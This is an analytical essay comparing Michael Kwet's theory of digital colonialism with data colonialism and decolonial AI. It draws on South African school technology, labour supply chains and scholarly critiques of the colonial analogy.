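# Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" compared with data colonialism and decolonial AI

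## What does Kwet mean by digital colonialism?

Michael Kwet defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. He holds a doctorate in sociology from Rhodes University in South Africa and works at the University of Johannesburg. Tekano, a South African fellowship programme for health equity, lists him as a senior researcher at the university's Centre for Social Change. He has also been a visiting fellow of the Information Society Project, a research centre at Yale Law School.

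Kwet claims that a handful of technology companies, mostly from the United States rather than China, dominate the Global South because they own the software, hardware and networks those countries depend on. The Global South is the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Other writers used the phrase "digital colonialism" before him, often more loosely. Two related ideas have different starting points. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias write of "data colonialism", a new stage of colonialism in which companies appropriate human life as data for profit. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac propose "decolonial AI", which uses decolonial theory to foresee and correct colonial patterns in artificial intelligence.

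Colonialism ordinarily means that one people rules another's territory, often settling there, and uses the land and labour for its own benefit. Imperialism is broader, since a state can extend its power through trade, debt or military threats without governing other territories. Coloniality is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for the hierarchies of race, knowledge and power that outlast formal colonial rule. Kwet uses "colonialism" and "imperialism" interchangeably. By these definitions, he describes something closer to imperialism, because the countries concerned govern themselves.

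### From ownership to dependency

Kwet worked out the argument in his 2019 dissertation and in a *Race & Class* article the same year. In 2021 he restated it for general readers in an essay for the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation in Amsterdam. All three works are titled *Digital Colonialism*.

Kwet's argument begins with what he calls the means of computation, meaning software, hardware and network connectivity. He takes this list from Eben Moglen, an American law professor and free software advocate. He also takes an idea from Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, that computer code regulates behaviour much as the layout of a building does. Kwet adds that when a foreign company owns the code, it makes rules inside someone else's country. One of his examples is Facebook's Free Basics, which gave poor users a selection of websites, chosen by Facebook, through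 its own app. By 2018 Facebook's Internet.org programme had brought in more than 100 million people in over 60 countries, though several governments had stopped Free Basics by then.

This control brings in rent, meaning income from owning something other people have to use. In the dissertation's example, Uber kept 25 per cent of each fare in South Africa. Control also brings in data about users, which companies use to sell advertising. Kwet cites research from 2017 and 2018 that found hidden trackers in about seven in ten apps in Google's app store. He also cites the *Financial Mail*, a South African magazine, which reported in November 2017 that Google took about 70 per cent of the country's online advertising revenue, social media took 12 per cent and South African media took 8 per cent.

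The companies then use the data to improve their services. Machine-learning systems find patterns in large numbers of examples, so the company with the most users has the most examples, offers a better service and attracts more users. Network effects also favor the largest company. A messaging app, for example, is more useful to each person when more people are on it. The cost of server farms keeps newcomers out. According to Kwet, countries that supply the users and the data end up relying on companies they cannot match.

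Kwet's theory also covers surveillance by US intelligence agencies, which draw on the companies' data, as Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the PRISM programme revealed. Kwet argues too that elites in the South come to treat the American version of the digital future as the only one available, which he calls tech hegemony. His main example is the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase from the World Economic Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, that South African politicians and journalists had enthusiastically adopted.

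The evidence for ownership, which comes from market shares, is firmer than the evidence for its economic effects. Kwet concedes in the dissertation that researchers have done little work on how much a country loses as a result. He relies on press reports and on a 2014 study by Murphy, Carmody and Surborg of small wood and tourism businesses in South Africa and Tanzania, which found that digital technology introduced new middlemen and on balance favoured foreign-owned firms. He infers from the feedback loop that the South will produce no serious rivals, but the loop does not always keep competitors out. His own list of dominant firms in *Break the hold of digital colonialism*, a 2018 *Mail & Guardian* article, includes Taxify, an Estonian company that competed with Uber in South Africa.

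### The parallel with classic colonialism

According to Kwet, European colonialism depended on owning territory and infrastructure, on extracting labour, knowledge and commodities, and on state power. He then matches its parts to digital counterparts, mainly in the 2021 essay.

| Classic colonialism | Kwet's digital counterpart |
|---|---|
| Railways and sea ports | Undersea cables, some with strands that Google or Facebook own or lease; proprietary software and company clouds |
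| Heavy machinery | Server farms, chiefly Amazon's and Microsoft's |
| Raw materials for the mother country | Data, which companies abroad process |
| Manufactured goods for the colony | AI-based services for users in the South |
| Engineers who planned the extraction | Programmers on $250,000 a year or more |
| Exploited workers | Miners in Congo and Latin America, data labellers in China and Africa, content moderators in Asia |
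| Structures for watching workers | Platforms, and agencies such as the US National Security Agency |

Kwet's main analogy is the railway. Colonial powers in Africa often built lines straight from the interior to ports and military stations, with few connections for the people in between. These routes served the coloniser no matter who rode the trains. Kwet argues that proprietary software, which its owner forbids users to change, works in the same way. South Africans may use it every day and benefit from it, but they still send fees and data abroad when they do.

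The right-hand column has no entry for land. Kwet acknowledges this, writing that the companies colonise technology "instead of the conquest of land". The Institute of Race Relations, which publishes *Race & Class*, quotes this line from the article.

The division of labour is the least metaphorical part of Kwet's parallel with colonialism. In *Big Tech's Colonial Takeover with Michael Kwet*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, he describes an unequal exchange in which countries that own the lucrative parts of the digital economy earn far more than countries that supply minerals and routine work, such as labelling images to train AI. According to the 2021 essay, the Democratic Republic of the Congo supplied more than 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, and a content moderator in India could earn as little as $3,500 a year, after a rise from $1,400. Lithium miners earned $300 to $1,800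 a month in Argentina and around $9,000 in Australia. The lithium figures slightly weaken his argument. Australian miners occupy the same place in the supply chain as Argentine miners but earn many times more, so ownership of the technology cannot fully explain the gap.

### Why the cloud matters

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share, whether or not they paid for it. The programmer Richard Stallman founded the free software movement, which is concerned with who controls a computer. To show what that control can do, Kwet gives the example of Ubuntu, a version of the free operating system GNU/Linux. The company behind it, Canonical, once connected users' desktop searches to Amazon. Users objected, and programmers could release copies of Ubuntu without the feature, which nobody outside Microsoft can do with Windows. Canonical withdrew the feature.

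Users have this power only when the program runs on their own machine. With a cloud service such as Google Docs, Google's servers run the program and send the user the result. Even if Google published all the code for Docs under a free licence, users still couldn't change the copy on Google's servers. A company can therefore build its cloud out of free software, as Microsoft does in part with Azure, without giving its users any of that freedom. Kwet concludes that good licences are no longer enough and that people also need to own the hardware.

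The reasoning applies whoever owns the server. A cloud owned by the South African state takes the same control away from a teacher or pupil, and Kwet objects to the one the country's education department was building. So his first objection to the cloud is that it is centralised. His second is to foreign ownership, which is what makes the matter colonial.

### South African schools

Kwet came to the theory through his work on schools. He told The Good Robot that he had started with education technology in South Africa, found the large companies already there, and only then asked what they wanted from the wider economy. His dissertation, which draws on policy documents and interviews with officials, companies, charities and digital rights experts, starts from a mismatch between government policy and the software schools used. In 2007, after a series of government papers had warned about dependence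 on foreign suppliers, the South African cabinet adopted a preference for free software in the public sector, but most schools with computers ran Microsoft products.

In October 2015 President Jacob Zuma launched Operation Phakisa Education, a plan to quickly bring digital technology into every public school (*phakisa* means "hurry up" in Sesotho). The details were worked out in a four-week workshop at a Johannesburg hotel. Its 120 participants included Microsoft, Google, Intel and Hewlett Packard, and all of them were bound by a non-disclosure agreement. The education department had still published no account of the plan when Kwet finished writing in March 2019. In his interviews he learned of cloud software that would adapt lessons to each pupil and dashboards that would let officials follow what schools were doing.

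Microsoft had a long head start, having offered its software to all schools as a donation in 2002. By 2004, 6,000 schools had received it. In 2003 Microsoft began a five-year national government contract that Kwet values at $250 million, during which it trained 17,000 teachers to use its products. The government renewed the contract for three years in 2008. Provinces then began to sign their own agreements with Microsoft, and five of the nine had one by 2018. That count is hard to check because a Microsoft employee declined to tell Kwet which provinces they were. In his 2021 essay, Kwet gives the figure as "at least five" and also reports a partnership between Microsoft and the mobile operator Vodacom.

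Google came later and had less success. Its classroom software is free for schools, and in 2021 it was working with a local startup, CloudEd, to win a first provincial contract. By March 2017 it had trained a million Africans in digital skills, but only 70,000 of them were in South Africa, compared with 450,000 in Nigeria. Google blamed a lack of interest from the South African government and universities, which seems at odds with calling it a coloniser.

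The Michael and Susan Dell Foundation, the charity of Dell's founder and his wife, supplies a platform called Data Driven Districts, which gathers marks, attendance and "social issues" from schools and presents them to officials. In 2016 schools uploaded the data weekly, and the platform used only four of the twelve modules in the government's school administration software. Kwet sees the platform as groundwork for constant surveillance of teachers and pupils. One of his interviewees described a more ordinary purpose, which was to catch schools that registered nonexistent pupils to get an extra teacher. There were also plans to follow people from school into work. Microsoft had proposed an Office 365 account that pupils would keep for life, with data going back to the education department, but the department had not adopted the proposal when an official described it to Kwet in 2015. A Dell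 Foundation employee doubted that anything so elaborate would run in real time soon.

Kwet finds no military or economic threat behind these choices. Officials told him that they wanted dependable support, or that the licence did not matter as long as the software served education. He attributes their answers to poor knowledge of technology, politicians' liking for showy launches and tech hegemony. The interviews also fit a simpler explanation, that schools short of money took what companies offered. Marlien Herselman, who worked on a rural schools project, told Kwet that he was bringing "American things to South Africa" and that privacy and copyright were the last of her worries, though she later acknowledged that his questions deserved thought.

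His later idea of "infrastructure-as-debt" handles this better. In *Digital Colonialism and Infrastructure-as-Debt* (2022), Kwet uses the phrase to describe how foreign companies invest in infrastructure to capture a market for the long term. His example on the podcast is the Tshimologong Precinct, a technology hub of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, which Microsoft and IBM helped to fund. The university owes the companies no money, but it has a reason to teach their products and keep quiet about their other business. Scarcity is therefore part of Kwet's explanation here instead of a rival to it. Kwet infers that the money produced the silence, and supports this by noting that the hub's published material hardly mentions free software.

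### How far "Marxist" fits

In his dissertation, Kwet draws on anarchism, which he also calls libertarian socialism, and on the free software philosophy of Stallman and Moglen, though readers may take him for a Marxist because he writes about class, empire and ownership. Anarchists, as he presents them, want to abolish capitalism, as Marxists do, but oppose Marx and Engels's proposal in the *Communist Manifesto* to hand its property to the state. He also rejects the view of some classical Marxists that the economy determines the rest of society. Free software suits this outlook because users can change it directly, without waiting for a company or a government.

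Kwet's use of the term "ruling class" is not enough to make his work Marxist, since his anarchist sources use it too. He follows the sociologist Lucien van der Walt in dividing South Africa's ruling class into private capitalists and state managers. His later work is closer to Marxism. "Means of computation" echoes Marx's "means of production", the 2021 essay has a long passage on exploited labour, and the idea of unequal exchange comes from Marxist theories of trade between rich and poor countries. All of his work can accurately be called socialist, the word Kwet uses for his own programme. Much of his economics from 2021 onwards is Marxist, but that label leaves out the distrust of the state he began with.

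### From free software to degrowth

Kwet first proposed fairly modest technical remedies. In the 2018 *Mail & Guardian* article, he wanted schools to replace Big Tech products with free software and FreedomBox networks, and activists to press the government for subsidies. A FreedomBox is a small, cheap home server that stores the owner's files and can host email or social networking without relying on a company to run the service. A 2017 feasibility study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Kwet cites, found that such systems could counter the concentration of platforms but needed more money and development and struggled to reach the general public.

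By 2022 Kwet was proposing to change who owns the whole system. He did so in "The Digital Tech Deal: a socialist framework for the twenty-first century", an article listed in Bot Populi's profile, *Michael Kwet*. He returns to the plan in his book *Digital Degrowth* (2024) and ties it to degrowth, the view that economies must use less energy and fewer materials to stay within ecological limits, with redistribution from rich countries to poor ones. In a review of the book, Daire Ní Chnáimh describes a ten-point programme that would end intellectual property, bring internet infrastructure, platforms and data into social ownership, abolish the advertising industry and stop manufacturers designing devices to wear out. Kwet also calls for a boycott of Big Tech and expects change to require strikes and civil disobedience on an unprecedented scale.

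Kwet's turn to ecology widens his criticism of AI. In 2018 and 2019, he criticised AI because it needs huge quantities of data and so favours the companies that already have it. In the book, he also blames it for the harm done by the activities it speeds up. He argues that Microsoft and Amazon damage the environment if their products lock farmers into industrial agriculture, even when the drones and software emit nothing themselves. Ní Chnáimh puts Microsoft's sale of AI tools for oil extraction in the same category.

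Parts of the programme already exist. According to Ní Chnáimh, all schools in the Indian state of Kerala use free software, which is roughly what Kwet wanted for South Africa. Hardware is much harder, because making a phone takes mines, refineries and factories in several countries, whereas anyone can copy a program at almost no cost. Kwet admits that nobody has yet worked out how to "socialise the multifaceted supply chain across borders". Ní Chnáimh warmly recommends the book but doubts that manufacturing on equal terms is possible under capitalism, and wishes Kwet had spent more time defining digital colonialism and distinguishing it from other kinds.

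## How do data colonialism and decolonial AI differ from Kwet's account?

Kwet's theory is about who owns digital infrastructure. Nick Couldry, a media sociologist at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, write about what companies take from the people who use it. They set out their theory of data colonialism in a 2018 article and two books, *The Costs of Connection* (2019) and *Data Grab* (2024). Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac proposed decolonial AI in 2020, mainly for researchers who build AI systems.

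### Data colonialism

Couldry and Mejias compare the taking of data today with the European seizure of land, labour and minerals from the late fifteenth century onwards. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they write that they use "colonialism" to name something real, not as a metaphor. Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi had used the term "data colonialism" in 2016, but only as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias argue that colonialism has the same function in both periods. It takes resources and makes the taking look normal, and capitalism then grows on those resources.

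Couldry and Mejias reject the comparison, often made by business writers, of data to oil because data about people exists only after someone has organised their lives to produce it. A taxi ride paid for in cash may leave no record, but the same ride through an app leaves a record of its time, route, price and rating. They call the arrangements between people and institutions that make such recording possible "data relations", and they expect these to become as ordinary as the relation between employer and worker. In a 2024 post for the London School of Economics, they call platforms "data territories", meaning spaces where everything people do automatically becomes data under the owner's exclusive control.

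Couldry and Mejias call the companies that do this the social quantification sector. It includes device makers, such as Apple and Samsung; platform builders, such as Google, Facebook and China's Baidu; data brokers, such as Acxiom; and businesses that depend on customer data, such as Netflix, Uber and its Chinese counterpart Didi. Couldry and Mejias also count the data that ordinary firms collect internally, for example in logistics. The list is far longer than Kwet's handful of US companies and would include nearly all large businesses.

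The theory of data colonialism also does not depend on where people live. The 2024 post describes a worker whose employer scores every gesture and delay, and a woman whose fitness app sells her information, with unknown effects on her health insurance premiums. Either could live in London or Lagos. However, Couldry and Mejias expect the harm to be worst where data colonialism overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism.

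Couldry and Mejias (2021) prefer colonialism to capitalism as a frame because of how they read history. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, they follow the historian Sven Beckert, who puts slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's development. Planters in the colonies worked out ways of managing people that later contributed to industrial growth in Europe and North America. Couldry and Mejias expect data colonialism to prepare a new stage of capitalism in the same way, though they cannot yet say what it will look like. This prediction is the boldest part of the theory and the hardest to check, because finding out whether data collection began a new epoch will take much longer than documenting how much data companies collect.

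Couldry and Mejias draw a historical parallel about consent between terms of service and the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spaniards sometimes read out during the conquest of the Americas. It told Indigenous people to accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement, but the listeners did not understand a word of it. People now accept terms of service with one click, without the time or legal knowledge to understand them. The historian Quinn Slobodian notes in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* that Couldry and Mejias use this parallel in two of their books.

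Couldry and Mejias argue that continuous monitoring damages the basic integrity people need in order to be selves at all, even when they have agreed to it. Clearer terms would therefore not solve the problem, and they oppose paying people for their data because it would make the collection look legitimate. Their 2019 article compares this collection to colonial conquest as described by Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defended conquest and was unusually frank about how it worked. In Schmitt's account, the colonisers first took the land by force, justified this by their supposedly superior knowledge, and then built a legal order on top of it. Couldry and Mejias see companies "occupying" human life in a similar way while legislators argue over the details. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, relies on consent and leaves continuous collection in place.

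In *Data Grab*, Couldry and Mejias describe colonialism, old and new, as a process with four stages: explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a mostly admiring review of the book, Arun (2025) adds that law helps companies to do all four. Her examples include California's Proposition 22, which lets Uber and Lyft avoid employment protections by treating their drivers as independent contractors. She finds Couldry and Mejias too optimistic about the law, which they mention mostly as a defence.

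Arun also doubts the comparison with stolen land, because a dataset sorts people into categories as well as taking something from them. She instead suggests the image of rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. On this view, much of the harm comes from how people design a system, and decolonial AI starts with that design.

### Decolonial AI

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) want people who develop AI, themselves included, to use the history of colonialism to foresee who a new system is likely to harm. When they wrote the paper, Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Png was at the University of Oxford. They state that the opinions are their own and not their organisations'.

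Mohamed and colleagues borrow the terms "metropole" (a centre of power) and "periphery" (a place under its influence) from dependency theory, which links the poverty of former colonies to their continued economic reliance on richer countries. They extend "metropole" to technology companies and "periphery" to consumers and civil society, so a periphery can lie inside a rich country. They also warn that such pairs can reduce people's lives to "the West and the rest".

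Their own term is algorithmic coloniality, the reproduction of colonial power relations through algorithms and the way people make and use them. It takes three forms:

- **Algorithmic oppression** is the use of automated systems that keep one social group below another. One example is hate-speech software that marked Black and queer vernacular as toxic.
- **Algorithmic exploitation** is the unfair use of people, often already marginalised, for the benefit of the industry. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because both countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain.
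- **Algorithmic dispossession** is the concentration of power, assets or rights in a few hands through policy. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on data flows, because they did not see their interests in it.

Mohamed and colleagues write that Cambridge Analytica meant to use the tools later in US and British elections, but Kenya voted in 2017, after the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016. The Osaka case was more an attempted dispossession than a completed one, because the three governments were able to refuse.

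The paper ends with three tactics. One is critical technical practice, an idea from the computer scientist Philip Agre, which combines building algorithms with questioning the assumptions behind them. For example, a researcher working on fairness would ask, during the technical work rather than in a later review, whom a given definition of fairness protects.

Reverse tutelage means the centre learns from the periphery. Mohamed and colleagues suggest dialogue across cultures, design with the affected communities, and documentation of what a dataset or model contains and where it fails. They give the example of a tool for scoring toxic language, whose developers improved later releases after affected users exposed its faults.

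Renewed affective and political communities are groups that are held together by solidarity rather than charity from above, and that have the means to contest a system and get it reversed. The paper names Data for Black Lives, Queer in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, as groups that already work in this spirit.

A company could adopt most of the remedies proposed for decolonial AI without a change of ownership. Mohamed and colleagues want policy-makers to question who owns critical data infrastructure, but they do not explain how anyone would take it over from a firm such as Google. Two of them worked for Google's laboratory. This does not discredit their argument, but it may help to explain why they propose remedies that developers can carry out.

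### The three accounts compared

| | Digital colonialism | Data colonialism | Decolonial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is controlled or taken** | Software, hardware and networks, and through them rent and data | Human life, in the form of data | Labour, rights and the power to decide how AI works |
| **Where** | The Global South | Anywhere, with the worst effects where older colonialism left its mark | Former colonies, and marginalised groups in rich countries |
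| **By whom** | US technology companies, with help from the US state and local elites | The social quantification sector, centred on the West and China | AI developers, companies, governments and international bodies |
| **Capitalism and colonialism** | US companies extend an existing empire | A new colonial seizure prepares a new stage of capitalism | Colonial hierarchies persist within capitalism |
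| **Remedy** | Social ownership, free software and decentralised networks | Boycotts, taxes and a challenge to data collection itself | Changes in how people design, test and govern AI |

Some cases fit only one of the three accounts. A foreign company that sells an office program and collects no data from it could still be a digital coloniser for Kwet, because it owns the code and takes the fees. Couldry and Mejias would have little to object to, since for them colonialism begins when companies turn parts of life into data for profit. A local firm that tracked its own customers would fit their account but not Kwet's. If a public body in the Global South wrote its own software to decide who gets welfare, and the software treated a minority unfairly, only Mohamed and colleagues would have a ready description of the problem.

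Kwet would agree with much of what Couldry and Mejias propose. With Juan Ortiz Freuler, they have worked to create the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the states that stayed out of both Cold War blocs. Its principles include boycotting technologies that extract data, persuading governments to refuse Big Tech's products (even free ones), taxing the companies to repair the damage, and returning data to those who generate it. Kwet also wants a boycott, and in *Surveillance in South Africa* he hopes for a movement to rebuild the digital ecosystem as a socialist commons. They differ in emphasis. Kwet puts ownership of the technology first, while Couldry and Mejias insist that every struggle over technology is also a struggle over knowledge, so they also want public education in decolonial thinking. Couldry and Mejias are wary of "technological sovereignty" when it turns into nationalism,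 and cite Russia and Iran as warnings.

### One school, read three ways

The South African schools that Kwet studied for his dissertation are a good case for comparing the three accounts. Suppose one school has laptops with Microsoft Office and an online platform that adapts lessons to each pupil. Only Kwet did fieldwork in these schools, so what data colonialism and decolonial AI would add is an inference from their general arguments.

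Kwet would see Microsoft securing a market. In his 2021 essay, he points out that many pupils have little technology at home beyond a basic phone, so they learn on whatever software comes with the school's device. Those who later become programmers may prefer Microsoft's products because they grew up with them. In his dissertation, he also classes lesson software that tracks pupils' clicks and mouse movements as surveillance. He has more trouble explaining what makes the tracking itself colonial, because companies track pupils in American schools too. In his theory, the colonial part is that the data and profits go abroad.

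Couldry and Mejias would start with the data collected from the child. Their 2024 post gives the example of a pupil whose every response and mistake is recorded by a platform "that never forgets or forgives". They name Microsoft among the companies that praise personalised learning without mentioning the power it gives them. This account applies equally well to pupils in Limpopo and Ohio, but it leaves out much of Microsoft's history in South African schools. The company's early donations came before most programs ran in the cloud. A copy of Office on an unconnected computer sends no data to anyone, yet those donations helped give Microsoft the position it now holds.

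Mohamed and colleagues would look most closely at the adaptive lessons. They would ask whose answers the system learned from, whether it misjudges pupils with a different language or schooling, and what part teachers had in designing it. The confidential workshop that planned the national rollout, which Microsoft and Google attended, was close to the opposite of reverse tutelage. But decolonial AI has little relevance to an ordinary word processor, and its remedies could strengthen the dependence that worries Kwet. If South African teachers helped Microsoft make the lessons fairer and more useful, the school would have one more reason to stay with Microsoft.

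### Does Kwet neglect knowledge?

In their 2021 article, Couldry and Mejias call Kwet's account more developed than earlier uses of "digital colonialism" and praise his examples of Uber, Google, Facebook and school platforms. But they worry that one could redescribe his account as "just 'global surveillance capitalism'" in a neo-colonial setting. Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's term for businesses that profit by recording people's behaviour and predicting what they will do. Couldry and Mejias conclude that Kwet says little about coloniality in the production of knowledge, and of data in particular.

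"Global surveillance capitalism" is Kwet's own phrase, and in his dissertation it is the heading for one part of the theory, alongside economic domination, imperial control, state surveillance and tech hegemony. The label fits that part well, but not the fees that a software owner collects or the power to write another country's code, since neither requires watching anyone. Couldry and Mejias could answer that these are still familiar capitalist practices in a neo-colonial setting. Kwet might not object, since he presents digital colonialism as a continuation of American empire and does not claim to have found a new historical stage.

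The complaint about knowledge is only partly fair. Kwet's 2021 essay, a version of which Couldry and Mejias cite, discusses what the economist Cecilia Rikap calls intellectual monopoly. Apple, for example, earns rents from its patents and branding, while Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles its phones, and the mining companies that supply the minerals take orders. Kwet adds that leading universities in rich countries dominate academic research, while weaker ones elsewhere often cannot afford to patent their findings or fight back when others take them. His description of classic colonialism includes the theft of Indigenous knowledge. In a 2022 article, he describes talk of the Fourth Industrial Revolution as "neomissionary doctrines", which comes close to a claim about whose ideas count.

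In these passages, however, Kwet treats knowledge as property that companies can own or as a message that elites can spread. Quijano, whose idea of coloniality Couldry and Mejias use, asked instead how European ways of knowing came to be accepted as the only rational ones. For Couldry and Mejias, the modern equivalent is the belief that collecting ever more data is the best way to understand human life. Kwet objects to who holds the data and what they do with it, but he does not examine that belief in the 2021 essay. He comes closest when he quotes Giselle Ferreira and her co-authors in Brazil, who complain that large companies process pupils' data in ways that make local circumstances irrelevant. It is therefore fair to criticise Kwet for lacking a theory of what counts as knowledge, but not for ignoring knowledge altogether.

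Couldry and Mejias have faced the same charge. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, Muldoon and Wu (2023) report Mumford's argument that data colonialism does not give a central place to the false universality of European knowledge or to how other ways of understanding the world are pushed aside. This seems too harsh. In their 2019 article, Couldry and Mejias quote Quijano at length on this subject and treat the claim that Big Data offers the only path to knowledge as an injustice in itself. Still, most of their theory is about how companies extract value, as Mumford suggests.

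### How narrow is decolonial AI?

Couldry and Mejias also think that Mohamed, Png and Isaac have a narrower focus. They read the 2020 paper as being about colonial power in algorithmic practice, not the wider transformation of society through data, and as using decolonial ideas to reform AI's fairness, accountability and transparency. This describes the paper's remedies better than its diagnosis. The paper also discusses low-paid workers who label data, national AI strategies and international development projects, and a fairer algorithm would not fix the problems in any of these areas.

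In later work, Muldoon and Wu combine decolonial theory with a study of how companies produce AI, including mining, data centres and the work of cleaning datasets. They use Quijano's "colonial matrix of power", which covers control of the economy, of authority, of gender and sexuality, and of knowledge, and they concentrate on the economy and knowledge. One of their cases is Sama, a San Francisco firm whose Kenyan workers read violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less harmful. The workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Kwet could use the same example without changing his theory, but Muldoon and Wu also ask whose values and knowledge the finished system reflects.

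*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) is more critical of reform than the 2020 paper, and much closer to Kwet's politics. "Disenclosure", a term borrowed from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, here means opening the development and use of AI beyond the limits of Western universalism. The essay warns that decolonisation will reinforce AI's injustices if it is only progressive reform in a "new suit", and calls for AI that serves something other than colonialism and digital capitalism. The 2020 paper's tactics are more modest, but developers can start on them without waiting for a revolution, and users had already shown that one of them could work by getting the toxicity tool corrected.

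## Does the comparison with colonialism hold?

Critics have mostly argued with Couldry and Mejias, because their account makes the most literal claim of the three, that companies are carrying out a new colonial seizure. Some of these objections also count against Kwet or decolonial AI.

### Violence and land

European powers took colonies by force and enslaved many of the people who lived there, but technology companies have done neither. Segura and Waisbord (2019), in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, call colonialism "unthinkable without violence". They agree that companies treat people as resources, as colonisers did, but prefer to call this "data extractivism". They also reject the comparison between terms of service and the Requerimiento, because the Spanish imposed their religion as part of a conquest. People who refuse Facebook's terms are not enslaved, though losing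 the use of Facebook may be a serious loss.

Couldry and Mejias never claimed that data colonialism was as violent as historical colonialism. They raised the question themselves in a talk at Harvard and answered no (Couldry and Mejias 2019). Their 2021 article explains that companies need less physical force because they build on more than two centuries of capitalist social relations. Historical colonisers also came to rely on methods other than force, such as law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. For Couldry and Mejias, the constant element is the idea that a few people are entitled to claim the world's resources.

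In their answer, Couldry and Mejias overlook that colonial courts and censuses came after military conquest. These institutions show that colonial rule can continue with less force, but not that it can begin without any. They could reply that today's companies profit from the earlier conquest. That is plausible in South Africa, where conquest shaped who owns what, but less so in the case of an office worker in London, whom their theory also covers.

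Kwet's argument has a similar gap, though he tries to fill it. In his 2021 essay, he describes Microsoft's business with police and prisons, including a surveillance platform that police in Brazil and Singapore bought, and patrol vehicles with facial recognition cameras in Cape Town and Durban. But these police forces answer to their own governments. The examples show US companies profiting from another state's force, whereas a colonial power used its own. Kwet also compares Africa with the Philippines under US rule, where American officials developed surveillance methods that they later used against dissidents at home. He suggests Africans are now test subjects for prison technology, but one of his main examples is a Moroccan company's prison software, and he admits it is unclear where the software is used.

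Decolonial AI mostly avoids this objection, because coloniality by definition outlasts conquest. It is more open to an objection about land. Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, write about settler colonialism, in which the colonisers stay and make the land their home. For them, decolonisation means returning Indigenous land, and they object to phrases such as "decolonize our schools" that use the word for other kinds of reform. They do not discuss AI, but their objection applies here too, because Mohamed and colleagues' tactics could all succeed without anyone returning any land. Tuck and Yang accept that critical awareness is worth teaching, but not as a substitute for giving up stolen land.

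They also warn against "colonial equivocation", which means calling many kinds of oppression colonisation without explaining each group's relationship to settlers. This is a problem for data colonialism, because if everyone with a phone is colonised, a shopper in Ohio appears to be in the same position as Native Americans whose ancestors lost their land there.

Kwet's comparison holds up better here than one might expect. Tuck and Yang also describe an "external colonialism", which takes things from Indigenous people's lands, including minerals for high-tech devices, to enrich the colonisers. Cobalt mining in the Congo fits that description, whether or not software licences do. Kwet's remedy is more doubtful on their terms. They quote the scholar Sandy Grande, who argues that Marxists treat land as a commodity just as capitalists do. A socially owned lithium mine could still stand on land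 taken from Indigenous people.

### Agency

In *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, Casilli (2017) objects to treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial. He wrote before Kwet's article and the theory of data colonialism appeared, so he was criticizing earlier writers. He cites research showing that France and Spain, both former empires, bought little online freelance work. The United States had gained influence over workers in Pakistan and Ukraine, which Casilli places outside its traditional sphere. It had invested relatively little in Latin America, despite its history of intervention there.

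This evidence weakens Kwet's argument only a little. He describes a modern American empire, so he has no reason to expect France or Spain to matter much. Pakistan is also an awkward example for Casilli, since it was a US ally for much of the Cold War. The Latin American finding is harder for Kwet to explain, because it suggests that digital work does not simply follow US power.

Casilli's other main complaint, which he calls the orientalism pitfall, is that such writers place formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency". They treat the Global South as a store of minerals and cheap labour, although people there also create things and enjoy themselves online. The criticism applies to much of Kwet's 2021 essay, in which people in the South are mainly miners, data labellers, moderators and users with basic phones. He does describe resistance, such as Peru's attempt to move its government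 away from Microsoft, and the wider adoption of free software in the early 2000s. But he says little about people who choose an American product for good reasons and are satisfied with it. The South African officials who told him they wanted dependable support may have been such people.

Casilli recommends "coloniality" instead, because it describes lasting patterns of power without claiming that the old empires have returned. Mohamed and colleagues made the same choice three years later, so his criticism supports their choice of term. Couldry and Mejias also use "coloniality", which is Quijano's term, but they keep "colonialism" for the taking of data.

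Another objection, from Segura and Waisbord, is that companies would have connected more people if they wanted to turn all human life into data. They point out that only 54.4 per cent of Latin Americans used the internet in 2015, and that better-off groups had gained most from its expansion. Couldry and Mejias reply that China moved to intensive data collection in less than half a century, and that US companies are already building connections in poorer countries. The Latin American figures are more than ten years old, so they cannot show how far the conversion of life into data will go. This objection is weaker against Kwet, because scarcity is part of his explanation of dependence.

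Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, finds Couldry and Mejias's idea of colonialism essentialist, meaning that they give colonialism a fixed nature and neglect its material history. He makes the same criticism of their ideas of the self and of companies that collect data, and challenges their claims about China in particular. Couldry and Mejias answer that businesses and governments promote data collection almost everywhere, so a critic needs a theory on the same scale. They add that they can hold such a theory without claiming that data collection works the same way everywhere.

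That is a reasonable defence of general theories, but it does not show that theirs has the right categories. Their social quantification sector puts Apple, a US data broker and a Chinese taxi app under one heading, which reveals little about how each deals with its government. Kwet is more specific about companies and countries, but his list of parallels also treats colonialism as a single process, even though British rule in India differed greatly from Belgian rule in the Congo.

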